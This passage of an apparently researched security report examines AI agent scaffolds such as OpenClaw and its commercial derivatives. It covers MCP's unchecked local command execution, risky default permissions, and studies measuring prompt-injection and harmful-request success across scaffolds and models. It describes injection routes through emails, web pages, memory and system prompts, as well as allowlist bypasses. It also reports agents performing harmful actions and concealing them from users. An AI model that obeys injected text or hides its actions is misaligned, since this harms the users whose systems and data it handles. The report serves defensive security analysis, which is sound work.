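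The institute blames the shared design for these repeated mistakes. That is partly plausible, since any assistant that fetches web pages and accepts files needs checks against request forgery and path traversal. But both mistakes are old and common in many kinds of web software, and the institute also found path traversal in an email skill that a vendor had added to OpenClaw. The institute has not shown that OpenClaw's design makes such mistakes more likely, because it did not compare the rewrites with similar assistants built on a different design. Its two examples are still a good reason for the developers of a rewrite to read OpenClaw's advisories and check their own code for each mistake.

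Some developers knew about OpenClaw's weaknesses and added defences, but two of these defences became weaknesses. In one assistant, a new device had to supply a six-digit pairing code, and the server limited the number of guesses. The server identified each device by information the device supplied, so an attacker could avoid the limit, guess the code and gain administrator access. It should have identified devices from the network connection. The flaw mainly endangers installations that are open to the internet.

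In another project, the developers scanned every skill for malicious code before the assistant could use it. But the project's feature for restoring saved work could replace the files of a skill that had already passed the scan, and the assistant would then run the new code without checking it. To fix this, the developers need to scan a skill again whenever its files change.

The scanner's weakness is hard to classify as new or recurring. OpenClaw had no such scanner, but 360 found a related flaw in how OpenClaw approved scripts. It checked that the user had approved a script but not whether anyone had altered the script afterwards. The two features are unrelated, but both teams mistakenly trusted a file because an earlier version of it was safe, so any count of recurring flaws depends on how broadly each flaw is described.

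### How MCP starts a local server

The most public argument about inherited design concerns MCP. An assistant can use MCP to reach a tool on another machine over the network. It can also start a tool's MCP server as a program on its own machine and exchange messages with it through standard input and output (STDIO), the basic channels through which programs receive and produce text. To start the server, the assistant needs a command, which usually comes from a configuration file.

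Developers rarely write this part themselves because official software development kits (SDKs) for Python, TypeScript, Java, Rust and other languages provide it. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published by the security company OX Security in April 2026, reports that these kits run the command without first checking that it starts an MCP server. If it doesn't, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run.

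This adds little danger on a personal computer if only the owner can change the configuration, because the owner can already run any command. The danger is greater if someone else can change it. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes products that let visitors or ordinary account holders configure MCP servers through a web page. In some coding assistants, prompt injection could make the model change the configuration file. OX Security also placed a harmless test package in 9 of 11 public MCP registries, but that is more a problem with the registries than with the kits.

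Letta and DocsGPT both had an ability that their developers did not mean to offer. Their web pages let customers connect to MCP servers only over the network, but the software behind the pages also accepted requests to start a local server, which an attacker could use to run commands on the companies' own servers. Both companies have fixed their hosted services, according to OX Security. The general remedy is to remove or switch off support for local servers wherever customers don't need it.

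### The ten products on OX's list

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists ten products with CVE numbers. One of them, Windsurf, is a commercial coding assistant, and most of the others are open-source projects that people can install themselves. The table gives their status in April 2026, with one CVE number corrected.

| Product | Type of software | CVE | Status |
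|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | Research assistant | CVE-2025-65720 | Reported |
| LiteLLM | Gateway to AI models | CVE-2026-30623 | Patched |
| Agent Zero | Agent scaffold | CVE-2026-30624 | Reported |
| Fay | Framework for digital characters | CVE-2026-30618 | Reported |
| Bisheng | Platform for business AI applications | CVE-2026-33224 | Patched |
| Langchain-Chatchat | Chatbot for searching documents | CVE-2026-30617 | Reported |
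| Jaaz | Design assistant | CVE-2026-30616 | Reported |
| Upsonic | Agent scaffold | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning added |
| Windsurf | Coding assistant | CVE-2026-30615 | Reported |
| DocsGPT | Document assistant | CVE-2026-26015 | Patched |

OX's original list has CVE-2026-33224 for both Bisheng and Jaaz, and The Hacker News (2026) repeated the error. OX's own advisory lists CVE-2026-33224 for Bisheng and CVE-2026-30616 for Jaaz, which Tenable's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026) confirms.

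Three of the ten products were labelled "patched", but the advisory names a fixed version only for LiteLLM, the stable release 1.83.7. It describes DocsGPT's official website as safe but lists version 0.15.0, then the latest installable version, as affected. It lists every version of Bisheng as affected and adds that the entry will change. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reported around the start of May that Bisheng and DocsGPT had released fixes, while Windsurf and Langchain-Chatchat had not confirmed any.

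The severity of the flaws is also open to question. OX rates nine of the ten as critical, including the one in Jaaz, but Tenable gives the Jaaz flaw a CVSS score of 7.3, which is high. The score is based on low ratings for damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, although Tenable's entry describes how an attacker could take over the whole system. If all three ratings were high, the score would be 9.8, so OX's rating is probably closer to the danger the entry describes.

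OX's advisory adds Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) and LangBot (CVE-2026-54449), two more tools for building AI applications, to the ten affected products. It also cites related flaws that other researchers reported separately, including one in MCP Inspector, a testing tool from the MCP project itself.

OX's figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers is much less certain than these individual cases. VentureBeat reports that the researchers found about 7,000 servers with STDIO connections switched on at public internet addresses and extrapolated the rest. The total is nearly 29 times the number they counted, and VentureBeat does not explain that ratio. Even the servers they counted are vulnerable only if an outsider can influence the commands they run. OX's direct evidence is that it ran commands on six live platforms.

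### OX's case against the official kits

OX wants to show that the fault lies in MCP and that ten products did not simply happen to have similar bugs. Its argument has five premises:

1. The official kits run a configured command without checking it.
2. Many products let untrusted people or text influence that command.
3. Other libraries pass the behaviour on, so a developer can acquire it without using an official kit directly.
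4. Developers will not reliably add the missing checks, and the kits do not warn them to.
5. A change to the kits would protect the products that depend on them.

OX concludes that any developer who builds on the official kits "unknowingly inherits this exposure" and that Anthropic should repair them.

Nobody seems to dispute that the kits run commands unchecked. The evidence that outsiders can influence the command is also strong for the products in which OX demonstrated it, but it does not extend to every product that uses MCP. If a vendor writes a fixed command into its assistant and nobody else can alter it, attackers cannot reach the flaw. The same test applies to flaws inherited from OpenClaw or LangChain.

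The developers of the intermediate libraries acknowledge passing the behaviour on but see nothing wrong with it. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post about the research, quotes several replies. LangChain's developers said that the author of an application must check input from untrusted sources. FastMCP's developers wrote that the MCP specification calls for starting a program. Google, by contrast, called the behaviour in its coding assistant Gemini CLI a known issue with no fix planned soon.

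According to VentureBeat, the only word Anthropic has put on the record is "expected". OX gives a fuller account, in which Anthropic considers the way the kits start programs a secure default and leaves developers to check input. VentureBeat explains the reasoning behind such a position. The kits exist to start programs on the user's machine, and anyone who can edit the configuration already has permission to run commands there. A strict limit would stop the kits from doing their job or move the danger into the programs they start.

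That reasoning holds for someone configuring a personal computer by hand, but not for a web service whose configuration a stranger can edit, or for an assistant that can edit its own configuration after reading a malicious page. Anthropic still has a good technical point that the check belongs in the product. A kit receives a command as text, and only the product has the information needed to determine whether its developer or a stranger wrote it.

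OX has reason to doubt that developers will do the checking well. The Flowise and Upsonic developers knew about the danger and allowed only certain commands, but OX got past both defences because some approved programs can start other programs. Carter Rees, an AI executive, argued in a VentureBeat interview that a failure that appears in so many independent products is no longer an individual developer's mistake.

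The same two cases weaken the argument for one of OX's proposed remedies, a list of approved commands in the official kits, because a list that approved the same programs would have the same gap. OX's more detailed proposal avoids this problem if developers write out each complete command in advance and users can only choose among them. That would suit a business assistant with a fixed set of tools but would be a nuisance for programmers who install new MCP servers every week.

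OX also suggested that kits reject arbitrary commands unless developers switch on a setting whose name makes the danger obvious. This is the better idea for a general-purpose kit. Some developers would switch the setting on without thinking, but they could no longer allow arbitrary commands by accident, and a security reviewer could search a product's code for the setting. OX's claim that changing the kits would "instantly" protect every product is overstated, because each vendor would still have to install the new kit and release an update.

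### Comparison with other tools that run commands

ARMO, another security company, objected to OX's choice of target. In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026), its co-founder Ben Hirschberg accepts that the research is sound and that the products had real bugs, but argues that many ordinary tools also run commands from configuration files. Installing a package with npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, can run a command the package's author chose. Jupyter, a program widely used in data science, has started programs specified in a very similar kind of file since about 2015.

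Hirschberg thinks it is more useful to ask what a tool requires before it runs such a command. He rates several tools on this.

| Tool or feature | What the tool requires | Hirschberg's rating |
|---|---|---|
| direnv, which loads settings for a project | Approval of the file's exact contents, and new approval after any edit | Strong |
| Automatic tasks in the code editor VS Code | One decision to trust the folder | Medium |
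| MCP in Claude Desktop and Cursor | Approval of each server and a restart | Medium |
| npm installation scripts | Nothing, unless the user has switched scripts off | Weak |
| Start-up commands for development containers | Nothing | None |
| Plugins for Docker's command-line tool | Nothing | None |

The comparison is fair to MCP as people use it in Claude Desktop and Cursor, but less fair to the products on OX's list. Claude Desktop and Cursor supply the approval step themselves, so a developer who builds a web service with an official kit has to write their own. OX found that Windsurf could add and start a new MCP server without asking its user to approve it.

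Hirschberg's example of Git helps more in deciding where the flaw lies. Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, runs scripts called hooks, and nobody regards this as a vulnerability. In 2024 Git had a serious vulnerability, CVE-2024-32002, that let a malicious repository install its own hook while someone was copying it. The fault was that outside data had crossed a trust boundary and reached the hooks. By that standard, MCP's ability to start commands is a feature, and the vulnerability is in each product that lets an outsider choose the command.

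His npm example, however, gives OX some support. npm's installation scripts are a familiar feature, but in September and November 2025 a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud used them to infect more than 795 packages. Hirschberg notes that pnpm, a rival package manager, controls these scripts more strictly, so an upstream project can tighten a risky default without removing the feature.

Both authors agree that AI agents make these files more dangerous. Developer tools generally rely on a person to check a configuration file before anything runs it, but an agent can write one after reading a malicious web page. Hirschberg recommends direnv's method, in which any edit cancels the earlier approval. That method would also have prevented the two flaws that 360 found in the approval of scripts and the scanning of skills. Neither company is neutral, since both sell security products and OX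 added detection of this problem to its platform.

A product that contains an official kit inherits the ability to start arbitrary commands, but this becomes a vulnerability only if the product's own developers let untrusted people choose the command. That mistake is a recurring flaw, and the kits make it easy to commit. A company that wrote its own MCP software from the specification, sharing no code with anyone, could make the same mistake, because its software would also need to start local programs.

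### Changes to MCP since April

Anthropic changed its security guidance nine days after OX first contacted it in January 2026, to say that developers should use STDIO connections with caution. VentureBeat quotes the researchers as saying that this "didn't fix anything". Around the start of May, VentureBeat reported no change to the behaviour of the kits or the specification. Anthropic had donated MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, so it is no longer the protocol's sole owner.

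A large revision of MCP followed on 28 July 2026. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) lists the main improvements as simpler connections over the web, a standard method of authorisation and support for tools that supply their own user interfaces. None of these restricts the commands a kit can start on a local machine. Kale, who builds agent systems for businesses, argues that the revision shifts more security enforcement from the protocol to developers, which is the opposite of what OX asked for.

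It is unclear whether any official kit has added its own check since May. A vendor therefore cannot assume that a newer kit will protect its assistant, and has to find out how the kit version it uses handles configured commands and who can change them.

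## Tool permissions and other default settings

A company that builds an assistant on OpenClaw inherits its default settings along with its code. Some of these are permissions, which determine what an agent may do until a user or administrator changes them. Since April 2026, for instance, OpenClaw has by default let its agent run commands on the owner's computer without asking first. If a product keeps this default, all its customers start with it, and many probably don't know that anyone chose it.

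### Defaults, coding flaws and misconfigurations

OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, so an agent that reads files elsewhere on the computer is working as the developers intended. By contrast, OSV's *CVE-2026-42434* (2026) describes a coding flaw in the sandbox's enforcement that let a sandboxed agent run commands on other machines connected to the Gateway. OpenClaw fixed this flaw in version 2026.4.10, but the fix doesn't help an owner who never turned the sandbox on.

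A misconfiguration is an unsafe setting that the owner or administrator introduced, often by accident. OpenClaw has an audit command that looks for misconfigurations, including cases where owners have configured a sandbox but left it off. These owners have made a mistake, but they are exposed because the sandbox is off by default.

A coding flaw can also produce a weak setting. OpenClaw had a guard to stop the model from changing settings reserved for the owner, but according to OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc*, it didn't cover several of them, including the sandbox policy, the Gateway's authentication and the list of MCP servers. A model under an attacker's influence could have changed these permanently if it had access to the owner's configuration tool. Version 2026.4.20 extended the guard, but an owner who installed it would still need to check the settings, because an attacker's change could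 look like the owner's own choice.

Public vulnerability records are not a reliable way to identify risky default settings. OpenClaw's security guide describes running commands without approval as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", so the project has no reason to publish an advisory about it. A customer could check an assistant against every OpenClaw advisory, find that the vendor has installed every fix, and still have an agent that runs commands without approval.

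### What OpenClaw allows at the start

Five default settings largely determine what an attacker could do with an agent. The table lists OpenClaw's defaults, according to its 2026 documentation and release notes.

| Setting | OpenClaw's default | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | File and command tools on in new local installations | The agent can alter the computer as well as talk |
| Approval | None for commands on the Gateway's machine | Nobody sees a command before it runs |
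| Sandbox | Off | Commands run directly on that machine |
| Privileges | Those of the account that runs the Gateway | The agent can usually reach whatever that account can |
| Network | Local connections only on an ordinary computer; wider access in container images | Outsiders cannot normally connect, unless the owner or vendor uses a container |

OpenClaw's *Security* calls the project's defaults "conservative", which is a fair description of the defaults for outside access. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the Gateway accepts connections from other machines only if it has a working way to authenticate them. Most chat channels respond to an unknown sender with a pairing code and don't pass the message to the agent. Group chats must be on an allowlist.

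The exceptions include a few workplace channels, which trust everyone in the workspace. Container images are another exception. They accept connections from other machines, so the developers tell owners to use authentication with them. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, and companies commonly use containers for cloud services. A vendor that runs OpenClaw in a container may therefore start with the wider network setting without choosing it.

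The defaults are much less strict once a message has reached the agent. OpenClaw's developers assume that the person giving instructions owns the machine and would approve the commands anyway. That assumption is reasonable for a programmer experimenting at home, but the agent also reads emails and web pages written by people who have no permission to message it, and the controls on senders do not check that text. The developers generally do not treat prompt injection alone as a vulnerability.

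OpenClaw's sandbox is strict when the owner turns it on. The standard container has no network access, cannot alter its own system files and runs without administrator rights. It also has no access to the agent's usual working folder, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*. If the owner has told OpenClaw to run a command in a sandbox and none is available, the command fails instead of running directly on the computer.

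These restrictions help explain why the sandbox is off. An assistant with no network connection and no access to the user's documents can do little office work, so somebody has to decide which folders and services it needs. OpenClaw leaves this decision to the owner. A vendor usually knows more about what its product is for and could decide in advance, for example by giving an expense assistant access to one folder of receipts.

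Two other defaults matter if several people or agents share an installation. An agent with the messaging tool can send messages across conversations and services, so a request in a web chat could lead to a post on Discord. Agents on the same Gateway can also message each other and see each other's sessions. A sandbox doesn't fully prevent this, because an agent outside it can still read the sessions of an agent inside. A vendor that puts a public-facing agent and an internal one on the same Gateway would need to change these settings to isolate them.

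### Three changes in spring 2026

OpenClaw's developers tried a narrower set of default tools before adopting the present one. CoClaw (2026), an unofficial blog, traces the narrower set to version 2026.3.2, released in early March. New local installations started with only messaging tools, and owners had to enable file and command tools themselves. According to CoClaw, the agent could still talk and remember the conversation but no longer seemed able to do hands-on work. The blog now directs readers to a troubleshooting guide for installations that only chat after an update.

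OpenClaw later lifted this restriction for new local installations, which went back to a set of coding tools that can access files and run commands, according to its changelog. Owners who had explicitly chosen a set of tools kept their choice. Then, in version 2026.4.2, OpenClaw stopped asking for approval by default before running commands, a setting described in the release notes as "YOLO mode".

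OpenClaw's changelog listed the March restriction as a breaking change, meaning that existing workflows might fail. It listed the reversal under fixes and, in April, the end of approval prompts among the ordinary changes. The two breaking changes in that April release only concerned where OpenClaw stores the settings for two web tools. Loosening a default may cause no visible problem, unlike tightening one, which gets attention because something stops working. A vendor that reads only the breaking changes before updating could therefore give its product more power without noticing.

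Updating can also loosen permissions in existing installations. OpenClaw now allows messages to cross between services by default, and installations that have never specified this setting adopt the new default when they update. Installations that explicitly forbid such messages continue to forbid them. The safest course for a vendor is to write every important permission into its own configuration, even those that match OpenClaw's defaults, so that later changes to those defaults don't affect the product.

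These reversals make it harder to work out what a particular assistant inherited. A vendor that copied OpenClaw in early March and one that copied it in early April could have started with opposite settings for tools and approvals.

### Version 2.0

OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, gave owners more ways to restrict an agent. It also added shared cloud sessions (Pogorelec, 2026, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*), so more people may now give instructions to one agent.

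The new version of OpenClaw can prepare code from outside contributors in a sandbox for untrusted code. It also stops Git hooks from running in the working copies it manages, unless an administrator runs a separate setup script. But OpenClaw's official release notes, *v2026.8.1*, state that "Direct execution remains the default". ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a report in The Register, also says the new sandbox is off by default and mentions critics who doubted that the security changes were sufficient.

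The optional tool sandbox is older than version 2.0 and is also off by default. The release therefore gave careful owners better protection but left new installations running ordinary commands directly on the computer. A vendor benefits from the new sandbox only if someone at the company turns it on and tests the product with it.

Each session can now have one of four permission modes: read-only, guarded, workspace or full access. Only administrators can choose full access. A restriction on a single request can tighten the session's mode but not loosen it. Installing 2.0 does not change the settings of existing sessions that have no mode.

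The default, however, is full access. According to OpenClaw's October 2026 documentation, the tool at the centre of the April flaw can no longer write settings. To change OpenClaw's configuration, the agent sends a request through a separate tool, and OpenClaw checks what the agent may do before making the change. Permitted changes need a person's approval in a restricted session, but not with full access.

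Version 2.0 also made approval more reliable. After the owner approves a script, OpenClaw checks that the script has not changed before running it, which addresses the mistake 360 found in script approval. According to the notes, a script's behaviour can still change if other software it uses has changed. The check also makes no difference in installations that do not require approval.

Turning approval on is only a partial solution. In IBM's tests of proprietary agents, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues found that people could approve work without seeing the malicious instructions it contained (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026). Approval is more useful alongside a sandbox, which limits the damage if the approver makes a mistake.

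The default settings can weaken other protections in the same release. OpenClaw's new store for passwords and access keys can add a protected key to an approved web request without including it in the text the model sees. But the store does not encrypt its contents on disk and relies on file permissions to keep other accounts out. With the sandbox off, the agent's commands normally run under the same account as the Gateway, so file permissions alone may not stop those commands from reading the stored keys. The protection for keys in requests also doesn't cover commands in containers or on remote machines.

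A new default lets machines on a private network pair with the Gateway automatically if they pass an identity check based on SSH, a standard system for secure remote access. Owners who want to approve every machine by hand have to turn this off. OpenClaw is more cautious with browsers that connect through a trusted proxy server, which it enrols automatically only if the owner enables that setting.

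### What vendors do with the settings they receive

The same default may not be as safe or unsafe in a vendor's product as in the original scaffold, because the product has different users. OpenClaw is designed for one trusted owner who can decide how much access to give it. An employee who receives an assistant from an IT department may not know that it runs commands without approval, let alone have agreed to that. If several employees can message one agent, each can use all of the agent's access.

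OpenClaw advises companies to go well beyond its defaults by giving a shared agent its own machine or container, user account and browser profile, and by keeping employees' personal accounts and password managers off that machine. It says sharing is acceptable when everyone belongs to the same trusted group, such as one company team, and uses the agent strictly for business. A vendor that sells the default configuration to a whole organisation would be ignoring this advice, even if it had copied OpenClaw's code exactly.

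Microsoft has tightened access in Scout by giving the agent its own identity, separate from the user's, and credentials with a limited scope. With a separate identity, an employer can revoke the agent's access without locking out the employee, and can tell the agent's actions from the employee's in the records. Limited credentials reduce what an attacker could reach through the agent. These controls mainly cover online services. Scout can also run scripts on the user's computer, where containing an attack would require a separate limit on files and commands.

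Vendors can start from a strict configuration that OpenClaw publishes. It accepts only local connections, requires a token and keeps each person's direct messages in a separate session. It allows messaging tools but blocks commands, file tools, automation and the creation of other agents. Owners then restore individual tools as they need them. This is close to the narrower default that OpenClaw tried in March and then dropped.

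A vendor can also weaken a default. E2B, which provides isolated cloud machines for running agents' code, published OpenClaw setup instructions that switched off the check on a device's identity and let the Gateway accept connections from other machines. The instructions still required a token. OpenClaw calls switching off the device check a "severe security downgrade" and reserves it for emergencies and debugging. In a later version of the guide, E2B recommended restoring the secure setting after initial testing.

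It is hard to say whether a customer who followed the first guide had misconfigured OpenClaw. The customer ran the commands, but E2B wrote them. A beginner would have had little reason to question them, so a published setup guide can spread a weak setting much as a product does. The isolation of E2B's machines helps protect a customer's own computer, but not the email account or company database that the customer connected to the agent.

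The coding assistant Cursor loosened a default from a different upstream project, VS Code. VS Code's Workspace Trust feature asks whether the user trusts a folder before it runs the folder's automatic tasks. Oasis Security reported in 2025 that Cursor shipped with this feature switched off, so opening a malicious folder could run code on a developer's computer. Users could protect themselves by turning the feature on. Cursor's developers added this flaw by disabling a protection that VS Code already had, so an update from VS Code would not have fixed it.

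### An experiment with the same model

Settings and vendor features might make little difference if the language model decided whether to refuse a harmful request. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on this from 205 test cases they ran on OpenClaw and the five Chinese products in April 2026. The cases fell into 13 categories of harmful activity, based on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods.

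The researchers tested OpenClaw with two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5. The commercial product KimiClaw also uses Kimi-K2.5, so the second test allows a comparison of the two systems with the same model. The gap was widest for lateral movement, in which an attacker spreads from one computer to others on the network. These attacks succeeded in 8.33% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.67% on KimiClaw.

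Only 12 cases involved lateral movement, so the two percentages represent one and eight successes. A single different result would have changed either figure by more than eight percentage points. The table gives the counts for every category.

| Category | Test cases | Successes on OpenClaw with Kimi-K2.5 | Successes on KimiClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance: studying a target | 14 | 12 | 14 |
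| Resource development: preparing for an attack | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| Initial access: getting into a system | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Execution: running malicious code | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Persistence: keeping access | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Privilege escalation: gaining more rights | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Defence evasion: avoiding detection | 28 | 6 | 8 |
| Credential access: obtaining passwords or keys | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Discovery: exploring a computer and its network | 29 | 14 | 20 |
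| Lateral movement: spreading to other computers | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| Collection: gathering data | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Exfiltration: sending data out | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Impact: causing damage or disruption | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| **Total** | **205** | **50** | **84** |

If both products were equally vulnerable to lateral movement, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance slightly under 1% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the result, because this is the widest of 13 gaps, and the widest is more likely to be due to chance. The gap in exfiltration, where KimiClaw did better, is much less certain, since three successes against none would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time.

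The totals are more convincing, with attacks succeeding in 24% of cases on OpenClaw and 41% on KimiClaw. KimiClaw also had more successful attacks in 10 of the 13 categories. Changing the model mattered less in this experiment. OpenClaw had 40 successful attacks with GPT-5.4 mini and 50 with Kimi-K2.5, while the difference between OpenClaw and KimiClaw was 34. Other pairs of models might differ more.

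Both tests used Kimi-K2.5, so something other than the model must account for most of the gap between the products. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the software around the model, including better continuity between the steps of a task and "more permissive runtime behavior". Moonshot's own layer probably contributes, because it gives KimiClaw web access to a terminal and a plugin for moving files. OpenClaw also contributes, since KimiClaw sends its requests to an OpenClaw Gateway, which runs the tools. Moonshot's additions may have made OpenClaw's existing permissions easier to abuse.

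The experiment does not show which feature or setting caused the difference. The researchers did not turn individual defaults on and off, and the two installations may have had different OpenClaw versions, system instructions or network access. The roughly 1,200 test interactions also amount to about one attempt per case on each product, although a model can respond differently to the same request. To measure the effect of a default, researchers would need to test the same product repeatedly, changing only that default.

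Moonshot's additions may also have prevented some attacks. The word filter on its website could help explain why KimiClaw did better on credentials and exfiltration. However, many of the reconnaissance and discovery cases looked like routine technical support. An administrator has good reasons to ask which services are running on a computer, and a filter cannot easily distinguish that request from an attacker's first step.

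### Results for the other products

The remaining products are harder to compare because their models differed too. The researchers tested QClaw with Claude Sonnet 4 and AutoClaw with GLM-4.6V. Of the 205 attacks, 113 succeeded against QClaw, 102 against AutoClaw, 61 against ArkClaw and 33 against MaxClaw. Fewer attacks succeeded against MaxClaw than against OpenClaw with either model, so a commercial version is not always more vulnerable than the scaffold. But MiniMax's changes, the model and the cloud environment could each have contributed to that result.

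Comparing products that run different models can rank them in the wrong order. In the study's main table, OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini allowed none of the 14 attacks on credentials, while KimiClaw allowed two. But with Kimi-K2.5, the model KimiClaw uses, OpenClaw allowed four. The operating system may also have affected the results, since the examples from AutoClaw involve Windows and most of the others involve Linux.

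In QClaw, Tencent surrounds OpenClaw with a security sandbox, but attacks on credentials still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases and exfiltration succeeded in 12 of 15. These attacks may have succeeded without escaping the sandbox, because an agent can reveal a password that it has permission to read, and a sandbox that allows network access may let it send the password elsewhere. A customer would need to know what Tencent's sandbox blocks to judge how much protection it provides.

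Neither QClaw nor AutoClaw had the strong protection against harmful tool use that Wang and colleagues report. For QClaw, they count 17 successful attacks out of 84 at the stage where it runs tools, but the five categories they assign to that stage had 4, 5, 8, 24 and 6 successes, which add up to 47, or 56%. The figure of 17 is probably a typing error. For AutoClaw, they left the discovery cases out of the same calculation. Including them raises the attack success rate from 24% to 42%.

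## Whether prompt injection counts as a vulnerability of the scaffold

Strict settings limit what an agent can do, but a stranger's text can still influence what it tries to do. OpenClaw's developers close most reports of prompt injection without publishing an advisory. A vendor that follows only the advisories will therefore learn little about this weakness, even though its product probably has it.

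Prompt injection is partly a weakness of the language model, which can wrongly treat outside material as instructions. But the scaffold's design affects how often the model receives hostile text and how much harm results if the model follows it.

### What the scaffold contributes

The accountant's email is one way for hostile text to reach the model. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* also lists search results, web pages, attachments and pasted logs. It advises owners to keep web and browser tools off for agents that can use other tools, unless needed.

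The scaffold can also label text with its source. OpenClaw puts markers around outside material to identify it as external. It also removes certain control codes that some self-hosted models would read as the start of a new speaker's turn, which could let a web page pass for the user or the system. Even with these markers, the model can still follow an instruction inside them.

Wang, Ba and colleagues point out that if the agent saves a malicious instruction to memory, the instruction can keep influencing it in later sessions.

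The harm a malicious email can do depends on which tools the agent has when it reads the message. OpenClaw's Gmail connection gives each message its own session, but the agent keeps its usual tools and file access in that session. The developers recommend having a separate agent with few or no tools read untrusted mail and pass a summary to the main agent. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the summary could still repeat the malicious instruction.

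Sometimes an ordinary coding flaw in the scaffold makes prompt injection possible. OpenClaw used to copy its working folder's name into the model's system prompt without sanitizing it, so an attacker who controlled the name could add text to the prompt. The GitHub Advisory Database (2026) lists this flaw as GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4, with a CVSS v4 score of 8.6. Developers can fix a flaw like this regardless of which model the owner uses.

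### What the model contributes

Models differ greatly in how often they obey injected text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public competition in which attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so these rates understate how often agents did something harmful.

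Prompt injection succeeds much more often when attackers can retry and revise their injections. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections and then with up to 64 attempts per task, revised in response to the agent. The fixed injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. With revision, the rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and at least 79% for the other five. On more than a quarter of the tasks, attacks succeeded against all seven agents.

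Whether an injection succeeds also depends on the attacker's goal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared attacks that pursue an unrelated goal with attacks that steer the agent to a wrong result close to what the user asked for. On one set of tests, none of the unrelated attacks worked against Claude Opus 5, but 16.5% of the second kind succeeded within three attempts. A vendor can therefore lower the risk by choosing a better model, but a low attack success rate on one test doesn't show that a product is safe.

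### Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

The previous section's comparison of OpenClaw and KimiClaw held the model fixed but tested many kinds of harmful requests. Other researchers have since tested injected text specifically.

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) ran the same attacks on several scaffolds, each with its official default settings. In one part of the study, the agent had an ordinary task that required reading a web page or file containing malicious text. An attack succeeded if the agent saved that text to its own memory or instruction files, or installed a malicious skill. The table gives results for the five scaffolds tested on all 150 of these cases, with two of the four models.

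| Scaffold | GPT-5.4: attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.4: user tasks completed | Claude Sonnet 4.5: attacks that succeeded | Claude Sonnet 4.5: user tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 64.7% | 76.0% | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| NemoClaw | 37.3% | 68.7% | 60.0% | 76.0% |
| Nanobot | 52.7% | 78.7% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| ZeroClaw | 11.3% | 57.3% | 18.7% | 75.3% |
| SeClaw | 9.3% | 39.3% | 6.0% | 50.0% |

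With Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenClaw and ZeroClaw completed almost the same share of user tasks, but attacks succeeded more than three times as often on OpenClaw. Because the model was the same, the software around it, including its default settings, must account for most of the gap. ZeroClaw's advantage was in protecting text files, but it installed malicious skills slightly more often than OpenClaw did.

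NemoClaw is the most relevant case for inheritance because it runs OpenClaw inside NVIDIA's sandbox. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the sandbox made almost no difference. This is unsurprising because an assistant needs to write to its own memory, and a sandbox that allows this also lets it save a malicious instruction. NemoClaw did much better with GPT-5.4 but completed fewer user tasks.

The study probably overstates OpenClaw's vulnerability relative to the other scaffolds. The researchers developed their attacks on OpenClaw with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, kept those that worked, then tested the other scaffolds with the same attacks. SeClaw, the most resistant scaffold, comes from the laboratory that released the study's code. The results also depended heavily on the model. Attacks on ZeroClaw succeeded in 63.3% of cases with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 11.3% with GPT-5.4.

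An earlier study, *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three scaffolds, with malicious text in skill files, emails or web pages. Attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time on OpenClaw, 45.8% on NemoClaw and 48.6% on Nanobot. If the scaffolds were equally vulnerable, a gap as large as that between OpenClaw and Nanobot would still occur by chance about one time in five.

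Some of that study's percentages are also hard to reconcile with its method. Wei and colleagues describe 40 cases for each type of attack and one result per case, but they report a success rate of 33.3% for web pages on Nanobot, which is impossible with 40 cases. They may have counted repeated runs separately or used fewer cases. Still, both studies found that OpenClaw, NemoClaw and Nanobot were similarly vulnerable with a Claude model. The large differences appeared only with ZeroClaw and SeClaw, which their developers designed for security.

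Coding agents provide more evidence that a scaffold's effect depends on the attack. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI with the same models and the same malicious code projects. With one attack, Claude Sonnet noticed the danger in all ten runs in Copilot CLI and in none in Claude Code. With another, Claude Code did better. Claude Code has a checkpoint before it runs a command. Copilot CLI runs the command and then reports it, but its instructions include more security advice.

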